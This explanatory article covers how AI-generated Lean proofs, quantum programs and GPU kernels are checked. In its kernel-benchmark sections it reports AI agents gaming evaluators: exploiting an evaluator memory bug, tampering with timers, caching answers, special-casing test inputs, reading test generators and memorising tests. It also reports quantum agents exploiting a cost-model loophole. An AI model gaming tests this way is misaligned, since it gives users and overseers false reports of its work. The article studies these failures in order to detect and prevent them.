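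About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the error could easily have affected only papers without code by chance. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel checks each step, so a sign error that broke a step would make the formal proof fail.

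That protection covers only what the code proves. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

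Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may use a different argument from the paper. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", together with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is right, although the formal theorem is still proved. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof.

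Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translations from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop. This limit applies to a method that has to work for every text, so a mathematician can still compare one short formal statement with the theorem it is supposed to express.

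Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the OpenAI papers. He had no reason to expect them to fail, but until someone does the checks, the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't establish that its theorem has been proved in Lean.

### True for the wrong reason

In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs, and −1 is not one. Lean therefore returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative:

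$$a - b \;\text{ in Lean} \;=\; \max(a-b,\,0)$$

Suppose someone wants to state that 10 is a perfect square, which is false. An obvious way to write this is "there is a natural number *x* with *x*² − 10 = 0".

| *x* | *x*² | *x*² − 10 with ordinary subtraction | *x*² − 10 in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

With ordinary subtraction, no natural number satisfies *x*² − 10 = 0, because the left side goes from −1 at *x* = 3 to 6 at *x* = 4 and then keeps rising. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy the equation, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof that a solution exists. The proof establishes only that some square is no larger than 10, not that 10 is a square. Writing *x*² = 10, or using integers instead of natural numbers, restores the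 intended meaning.

In December 2026 Karazoupis used this trick on the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open problem. It says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers *n* from 6 upwards, his version should have asked for two odd primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*. He replaced the equation with a difference that had to equal zero:

$$(p+q) - n = 0$$

In natural-number arithmetic this holds whenever *p* + *q* is at most *n*, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every target. For *n* = 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0, although 3 + 3 is not 20.

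The submission used Lean's standard definitions of primes and arithmetic and added no axioms. An online version of comparator reported that the submission had passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis then used exact integer arithmetic to test the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers. The pair gave the right sum only for 6.

The kernels made no mistake, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis introduced the flaw deliberately, in a line that a Lean user could read in a minute, so the experiment does not measure how often such flaws occur or how often readers miss them. One numerical example exposed the flaw, which is a good reason to test formal statements on cases with known answers.

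Misstatements that make a theorem false are less dangerous, because a reliable kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A formal version that allows all natural numbers is false, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An accepted proof therefore shows that a statement is not too strong to be true, but the statement may still be weaker than the intended theorem.

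### Reading the Riemann statement

The statement that Alpöge's code proves is short. In ordinary notation, mathlib's definition says that for every complex number *s*,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\; s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1,\; \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each condition removes some values of *s* from the claim, so a reader has to check that they don't remove too much. An extra condition that exempted every zero with an imaginary part above a trillion would leave only a finite range to check. The actual conditions remove only the trivial zeros and the point 1.

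The statement excludes the point 1 because of another Lean convention. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, and mathlib's version gives about −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a version without the condition *s* ≠ 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Lean's value at 1 had been 0, Loeffler's version of the hypothesis would have been false, because 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. The value is not 0, so the two versions are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

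This history is a good reason to trust the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have tailored it to his proof. Other specialists had already looked for mistakes in the statement and found one.

A further check does not rely on mathlib's zeta function at all. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

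$$e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n$$

where *γ* is a constant of about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. A reader who doubts mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant. The derivation passed a full comparator run.

The release also proves a generalised hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The three formal statements of this hypothesis came with the release, so they had no such history of scrutiny. Rubinstein published an explanation of why they express the intended hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland also tested the effect of individual conditions in the statements. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Both would be false if they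 also covered zeros whose real part is 0, because some of these functions have such zeros. The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can still mislead readers, since many mathematicians use it for a much wider family of functions.

### When definitions become too long to read

The statements of the five theorems take up about twenty lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, calls the two files that contain them "the whole claim". The other 175,185 files are proof. The kernel would reject the proof if any of those files contained a mistake, so people can spend their time checking the first two, where a mistake could go unnoticed.

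Twenty lines are enough only because mathlib defines every term. When Sutherland exported the five statements with everything they depend on, the export contained 51,692 definitions, lemmas and other declarations. Readers do not have to check them all again, because mathlib's contributors have reviewed the library for years and many other projects rely on the same definitions.

Even a trusted library changes over time. Alpöge's proof and Sernau's shorter one use different versions of mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions matched but some of the definitions they depend on differed. He had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

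Much of the advantage disappears when a theorem uses ideas not yet in mathlib. Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Anyone who wants to know what a proof of it would establish has to read those lines or trust someone who has. The reading is difficult because a single wrong condition in a definition can change every later definition that uses it.

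The AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem. *Groups* are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. The file with Axiom's statement of the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

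He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were loose enough to include extra groups, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. Someone who knows the groups well still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

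## Programs proved correct: quantum algorithms and a compression library

Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody has tested. In 2026 AI systems used Lean to write quantum programs that no existing computer can run, and a file-compression library that runs on ordinary computers. A programmer could therefore test the library and find out what its proofs had missed.

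### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a program takes a whole number *x* and performs two steps:

1. Add 1 to *x*.
2. Set *y* to 2*x*.

The result must satisfy *y* > 10. A tester could try *x* = 5, 20 and 1,000 and find that the program passes each time. A proof can start from the requirement and work backwards. *x* must be greater than 5 before step 2 for *y* to be greater than 10 after it, so *x* must be greater than 4 before step 1. The program therefore meets the requirement for every starting value above 4.

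Computer scientists write this result as a *Hoare triple*:

$$\{x > 4\}\;\text{program}\;\{y > 10\}$$

The condition on the left, the *precondition*, must hold before the program runs. The condition on the right, the *postcondition*, then holds afterwards. Programmers rely on such conditions in every language, and in Lean a computer can check them. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) observes that in most languages they are at best written in comments, and a growing team soon loses track of them.

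Whether the triple is true depends on what "add 1" means. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but many programs store a whole number in 64 bits. The largest such number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 1 to it gives 0. If the program started with that number, it would end with *y* = 0, and the triple would be false. A proof about numbers with no upper limit applies to a 64-bit program only if the numbers stay small enough to fit in 64 bits.

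### Quantum programs that are too large to test

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. To simulate *n* qubits in general, an ordinary computer has to track 2ⁿ numbers, which is 1,024 for 10 qubits and about 10¹⁰⁰ for 333. It is therefore generally impractical to test large quantum programs by simulating them, and quantum hardware can't yet do the testing either. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), today's machines have only hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many useful algorithms.

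Ordinary computers can still test some restricted quantum programs. A set of rules called *kickmix* allows only operations that turn each definite input into one definite output, apart from a possible change of sign. A computer can then follow a single run without tracking 2ⁿ numbers for n qubits, but the rules exclude many operations that make quantum programs efficient.

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that used proof instead. Teams of AI agents based on Gemini 4 wrote quantum programs in Lean, each with a proof that it meets its specification and a proof of how many resources it needs to run.

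The proofs use a quantum version of the Hoare triple, in which a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, one basic operation flips a qubit. If measuring the qubit beforehand would give 0 with probability 0.8, measuring it afterwards gives 1 with probability 0.8. Working backwards from "the qubit measures as 1" therefore gives "the qubit measures as 0". In general, a triple is true if, for every starting state Δ,

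$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \models \Theta] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[P(\Delta) \models \Psi]$$

Here *P*(Δ) is the state after the program runs, and the two sides measure the degree to which the precondition Θ and the postcondition Ψ hold. The inequality covers both definite inputs and combinations of inputs.

Researchers wrote a specification for each problem and froze it before the agents started. The teams shared proved programs through a wiki and discussed unproved ideas at online conferences every four hours. Before a program could enter the wiki, a separate verifier rechecked it in a clean environment using comparator and confirmed that its claimed resource use followed from the proved resource use. The verifier helped filter out submissions that had bypassed the agents' local Lean checks. It also let one team build on another's program without reviewing the code.

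### How large are the improvements?

For most of the problems, cost means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of *T gates*, the operations that take the most resources to perform reliably on an error-corrected quantum computer.

| Program | Earlier cost | New cost | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | at least 1.08 × 10⁸ | 369,800 | 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
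| Light-driven reaction of a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The agents also improved a method for searching a long list with several queries at once. The new version finds every marked item in up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

Lean checked the resources the new algorithms need, but each improvement also depends on the earlier result chosen as the baseline. The arcsine baseline comes from a 2018 method. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a newer square-root circuit could lower it by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the improvement from 290 times to about 97. They were stricter with the molecule and the enzyme, where they first used later research to lower the published baselines. Against the published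 figures, the improvements would have been about 11 times for the molecule and 5 times for the enzyme.

Most of the arcsine improvement did not need proof. The agents first searched among circuits that kickmix can test and found one with a cost of 498,168, about 217 times lower than the baseline. They then worked in Lean and reduced the cost by another 26%, partly by using operations that kickmix cannot simulate. In separate work, Anthropic gave Claude eight circuit-design tasks and an automatic evaluator that checked and scored each design. Some of the designs improved on the best published circuits by a factor of ten or more.

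Proof mattered more for the fusion program, where it justified a shortcut that could easily look like a mistake. Part of the calculation depends on the number *n* of electrons at a point, and needs the value 1 − *n*. The agents' circuit produces cos(π*n*/2) instead, which is cheaper:

| Electrons at the point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value needed, 1 − *n* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Value produced, cos(π*n*/2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

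The circuit gives the wrong result for three electrons at the same point, but the laws of physics allow at most two. The specification covers only states that obey those laws, and the agents proved in Lean that such states never have three electrons at one point. The specification for the 47-atom molecule requires the right result even for physically impossible states, to match its baseline, so it rules out shortcuts of this kind.

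### What the cost model leaves out

The agents found that one specification counted a type of gate in a way that let them lower the official resource count without improving the circuit. The researchers and teams revised the specification. Lean's kernel could not have caught this loophole, because the proofs were valid. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which presents another Lean library for quantum programs, notes that a theorem's meaning depends partly on the units in which it counts resources.

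Even without loopholes, the resource estimate is only a rough guide to real machines. It leaves out measurements, many common gates, the error-correcting code, the physical layout of the qubits and the work of connecting distant ones. A machine that can run many T gates at once would finish sooner than the T-gate count suggests, and on an early machine, qubits may be much scarcer than time. However, all three simulations use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they remain better by this estimate whichever is scarcer.

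The resources listed for the enzyme program also cover only one run that starts from an exact energy state of the model. In practice, researchers can prepare only an approximation. If a run has a 10% chance of landing on the lowest-energy state, they need ten runs on average and must prepare the starting state each time. Earlier estimates also leave out the repeated runs and state preparation, so the comparison is fair, but the full computation needs more resources than the table shows.

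Shirobokov and colleagues accept that their simulations need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have. The program for the 47-atom molecule uses 6,033 qubits and about 100 billion T gates. The enzyme program needs only 333 qubits, but its scientific value is limited because ordinary computers can already calculate the energies in this simplified model of the enzyme. Those energies also would not establish which of the enzyme's states has the lowest energy, because the model omits effects larger than the difference between them. The researchers used the model because it is a standard benchmark, and they expect the improvements to carry over to larger models.

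### Testing a compression library that had a proof

The C library zlib compresses data and restores it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides, reports that a general-purpose AI system converted zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and proved the code correct. The result is *lean-zip*, and its main theorem is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for every compression level *ℓ* and all data *d* smaller than one gigabyte. This kind of theorem was not new. Senjak (2018) had written a compression program in Coq, now called Rocq, and proved that decompression reverses it. For lean-zip, ten AI agents wrote both the program and the proof.

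*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer tested lean-zip in April 2026 by *fuzzing*. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. The programmer first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

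One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip, so the agents didn't have to prove anything about it.

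The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated the total with 64-bit numbers, so the largest possible request wrapped around:

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 = 2^{64} + 23 \;\longrightarrow\; 23$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. Writing past the end of reserved memory is a *buffer overflow*, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this one. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The runtime is part of the trusted base, and lean-zip's proofs assume that it works.

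The report's title is misleading if "this program" means the compression functions, because neither bug contradicts the theorem about them. The bugs are still a problem for anyone who opens a malicious ZIP file with lean-zip.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, an impressive result that is only partly due to the proofs. Lean's rules prevent many memory errors even in code with no proofs, and Claude credited the language when it assessed the code without knowing about the proofs. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the tests are much weaker evidence than the theorem that the output is correct.

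An audit of the original C library found a serious buffer overflow, an infinite loop and a memory leak (James, 2026, *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*). The audit used different methods on a different codebase, so the number of bugs is not directly comparable, but it is informative that they were in the library's own code.

### Earlier studies found bugs in the same places

Nine years before the lean-zip test, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate by following a *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

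The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the *shim layer*, according to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols after looking specifically for them for more than eight months, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

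MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. For example, it may omit the requirement that a request take effect at most once. If a customer's computer gets no reply to a payment request, it may send the request again. A server that then charges the customer twice would still be correct under a specification that doesn't cover repeated requests.

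The same pattern appeared in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues tested it in a 2011 study, cited by kirancodes.me, and found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code.

These studies are good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover. They are less informative about a whole product's reliability, which depends on how much of the product the proofs cover and how well people tested the rest.

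### What to check before relying on a proved program

A user can start by asking whether a useless program would satisfy the theorem. If "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, because decompressing would always restore the original data, but they would compress nothing. The theorem alone does not guarantee that files get smaller or that other programs can read them. Evidence for compatibility has to come from elsewhere, such as the test suite that lean-zip passed or a formal version of the file format like the one Senjak wrote.

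Shirobokov and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the enzyme problem. Each candidate includes a circuit and the formula that converts a measurement into an energy. If the specification had required only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed, because the answer could be written into the formula. The researchers therefore required one circuit to give the right energy, to within 0.001 units, for every state up to 0.1 units above the lowest, which no fixed answer can do.

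The precondition needs the same attention. Lean-zip's theorem does not cover a two-gigabyte file. It also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip compressed, but a mail server has to open files from strangers, which could contain anything. Either the surrounding program must reject inputs outside the precondition, or somebody has to prove a further theorem about them.

Users also need to know which files the proofs cover, and should test the rest as they would any software. The lean-zip experiment took one weekend, so such testing need not take long. Tests should run on the compiled program with its real runtime, and users should install security fixes for that runtime even though the proofs have not changed.

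A program can return the right answer and still use too much memory or time, so both need separate checks. Lean-zip's main theorem sets no limit on either. The quantum work shows that a specification can include such limits, although their units have to match the resources that are scarce on the real machine.

A proof can establish that a program exists without producing one that is ready to run. The program for the 47-atom molecule needs 3,326,848 precisely chosen rotations. The Lean proof guarantees that suitable rotations exist and puts an upper limit on the resources they need, but does not list them. A known method could calculate them in a reasonable time, but nobody has yet done so at this size. The earlier program used as the baseline does not list its rotations either.

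## GPU code tested for correctness and speed

Most programs that AI systems write come with tests instead of proofs. Code for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, is a good example because its users care about speed, which can only be established by measuring it. A *GPU kernel* (unrelated to Lean's proof kernel) is a small program that does one numerical job on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so several companies now use AI systems to write them.

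### How an evaluator scores a kernel

The task starts from a reference program, usually in PyTorch, a Python library for AI. The AI system must write a kernel that gives the same output in less time. A typical evaluator works as follows:

1. It generates random inputs and runs both programs on them.
2. It rejects the kernel if the two outputs differ by more than a small tolerance.
3. It times both programs and divides the reference's time by the kernel's time to get the *speedup*.

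KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 such tasks, draws five random inputs per task, all of the same size, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026).

The evaluator needs a tolerance because two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals due to rounding. But the tolerance can also let through programs that use faster, less precise arithmetic. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in the common 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a value by at most about 0.0005. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.001 will accept the rounded value even if the task called for 32-bit arithmetic.

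The reference program serves as the specification, including any mistakes in it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dropped three KernelBench tasks because their reference programs always output zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and writes zeros counts as correct.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary program search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The company said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of only 1.34 over all 250 KernelBench tasks, with speedups of 50 or more for a few operations. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

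Outside users tested the claims within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it had closed many loopholes. Nikkei Asia (2025) reported that its chief executive, David Ha, said the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

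In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), which reproduces Sakana's statement, Gareth Halfacree notes that the company had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. The researchers therefore knew that their search exploited flaws in the evaluator, but they still missed a serious one.

Sakana published a revised study that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer system averaged a 3.13x speedup across 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49x across those without exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x.

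The benchmark is partly to blame. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found problems in about 40 of the benchmark's tasks, including slow reference programs and outputs that hardly varied between inputs. A slow reference can produce a large speedup without any cheating. Sakana reported a speedup of about 57 for multiplying by a *diagonal* matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The general method for multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices needs *n*³ multiplications, but multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales each row of the other matrix, which needs *n*². If the reference uses the general method, a correct kernel can be far faster by skipping the zeros.

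### How common are false speedups?

The best count comes from NVIDIA. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and had AI agents write fast solutions. Their evaluator rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking:

| How the submission earned its score | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
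| Changed the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer would not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved an earlier answer and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other methods | 29 | 0.7% |

The first row is open to dispute, because lowering precision is also a standard, legitimate way to speed up code. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within a tight tolerance. A person has to choose that tolerance, so whether lower precision counts as an optimisation or a cheat depends partly on the specification. The other four rows, which add up to 8.1%, are less disputable, since a kernel that changes the clock, for example, does not run any faster.

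The count covers only what the evaluator caught. The evaluator combined automatic checks with a language model that read the code, so it may have missed some exploits and rejected some legitimate submissions.

### What random tests miss

Suppose a bug affects one input in 1,000. A random test misses it with probability 0.999, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ:

| Random tests | Chance that the bug survives |
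|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |

A search makes these odds worse because it keeps the fastest candidates that pass. Code that skips a rare case does less work, so it can run faster than a correct kernel and then serve as a model for later candidates.

The calculation also assumes that the tests can trigger the bug. *ReLU*, a function used throughout AI models, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which made it 374 times faster. Further tests from the same range could not have exposed this.

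Other bugs depend on the size of the input. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a test of 24 kernels, nine of which contained planted bugs typical of language models. Testing with a wider range of inputs exposed all nine, and the 15 correct kernels passed. The researchers chose the bugs, so the result does not show how many unknown bugs the same tests would find.

### Omokage: bugs in programs that had passed

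Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, looked for unknown bugs. At the Japanese research institute RIKEN, they had 28 AI models each convert 30 numerical programs for GPUs, for a total of 840 sessions. The agents could not see the final tests. A fixed program checked each solution, and then a language model read the code and reported any bugs it suspected on inputs the task allowed. A second AI agent tried to reproduce each suspected bug by running the unmodified code.

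The first model reported 77 bugs in 67 solutions that had passed, and the second reproduced 56 of those bugs. The researchers then failed 28 solutions, half for wrong outputs and half for crashes, hangs and similar faults. They judged the other reproduced bugs to be borderline, for example because the output was still correct, and kept those solutions.

The first model had flagged all 67 solutions, so the 56 bugs found in them don't give a failure rate for all passing code. At most 840 solutions passed, so at least 3.3% of them had a bug serious enough to make them fail. The true share could be much higher because nobody searched for bugs that the first model had not flagged.

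Some of these bugs would escape almost any practical test. One solution by Claude Opus 5.5 worked until about its 2.5-millionth call and then hung. A test that calls the program a few hundred times would not reach that point, but a system that runs it continuously may.

### Private tests and realistic inputs

To measure what private tests add, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran each KernelBench kernel on four versions of the usual inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The last version exposes the ReLU shortcut, because the right answer for −0.5 is 0 and the shortcut returns −0.5. On the simplest tasks, these tests reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

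They also had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after all their corrections. Both models flagged the same six, and four of those were exploits. The exploits disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and generated new kernels. But the four kinds of test input are now public, so a future model could anticipate them.

An AI system that can read the program generating its test inputs may exploit patterns in them, even if the inputs themselves are hidden. In one task from *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), the agent had to find the first matching item in a long list. The generator always placed the only match between 40% and 70% of the way along, and some agents read the generator's code and searched that range first. Their code was correct for every list the generator could produce, but could return the wrong item if there was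 an earlier match. When the benchmark's developers added an earlier match, the evaluator rejected 35 of 84 answers.

Even without such access, a model can find shortcuts in unrealistic inputs. One Omokage task was to find the shortest routes through a network. The random distances included so many zeros that the shortest route between any two points always had length 0. Four models took advantage of this, and their code ran 24 to 78 times faster than the researchers' estimate of the hardware limit. The researchers replaced the random distances with measured delays between computers on the internet. In a second task, on systems of linear equations, the matrices had a special property that allowed a faster method, and five models used it. After the researchers changed both sets of inputs and ran all the agents again, the shortcuts no longer beat the limit.

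Zhang, Wu and colleagues classed both cases as reward hacking, but that label is debatable for the second. The task description stated the special property, so a method that relied on it met the specification. The fault was in the specification, which described a narrower problem than the one the researchers cared about.

They accepted other drastic shortcuts that hold for every allowed input. In a simulation with 239 time steps, eight solutions replaced all the steps with a single calculation, which is valid because each step applies the same linear rule. Such a shortcut doesn't help a scientist who needs the intermediate states. In a similar heat simulation, Gemini 4 Neon's shortcut ran faster than the fastest step-by-step program only when it could skip at least 256 steps at once.

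Private tests also reveal problems in ordinary software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead.

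Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap. An agent that builds two features properly but fails to make them work together has written a bug, and may not have exploited anything. The result is still the same for someone who relies on the visible tests.

### Protecting the timer and choosing a fair baseline

A GPU works separately from the processor that gives it instructions, so a timer can stop before the GPU has finished. SOL-ExecBench's evaluator therefore waits for all the work to finish before stopping the timer, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also gives the kernel fresh inputs for every run, clears the GPU's cache and fixes the chip's clock speed. People review any solution that might become a new baseline. One drawback is that the evaluator forbids running several streams of work at once, which some legitimate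 programs do.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead installs the kernel in a complete AI system and times that system's responses. The timer and the accuracy test run in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. Any work the kernel postpones either delays the response or makes it wrong.

An accurate timer can still give a misleading speedup if the PyTorch reference is slow. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which a single PyTorch setting turns on, but the standard KernelBench evaluation leaves it off. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned it on and also used the private tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, the fairer baseline had the larger effect, lowering the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88 by itself.

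The models, all available in May 2026, wrote those kernels without feedback from tests, and the averages use the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each task. Newer agents do much better. In Omokage, Gemini 4 Neon's passing solutions averaged twice the estimated hardware limit. Solutions can exceed this limit because the estimate assumes the original method and standard-precision arithmetic. A score above such a limit is a good reason to inspect the code, but it does not prove cheating.

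Besides speed, users need kernels to fit in memory, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct KernelBench kernels increased peak memory use. A kernel that scores well on the benchmark can therefore crash a larger system with no spare memory.

### Porting particle-physics code

Physicists use the program Geant4 to simulate particles passing through matter. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, used evolutionary search to convert two of its functions from CPU to GPU code. Their evaluator compares the GPU code's outputs with the original's, checks physical laws such as conservation of energy, and looks for memory errors. Lean proofs cover selected parts, such as the rule that the GPU handles each input exactly once. A separate set of tests, not used in the search, includes new input sizes and values near the points where the code switches branches.

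The researchers use "certificate" to mean a record of a combination of choices that failed, the requirement it broke and the evidence, whereas the word has so far meant a proof or solution. The system then blocks any later candidate from the language model that repeats the combination.

In a comparison that varied how the code ran on the GPU, certificates raised the share of candidates that passed the correctness checks from 55% to 90%:

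| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the correctness checks | 55% | 90% |
| Passed and ran over 10% faster | 50% | 80% |
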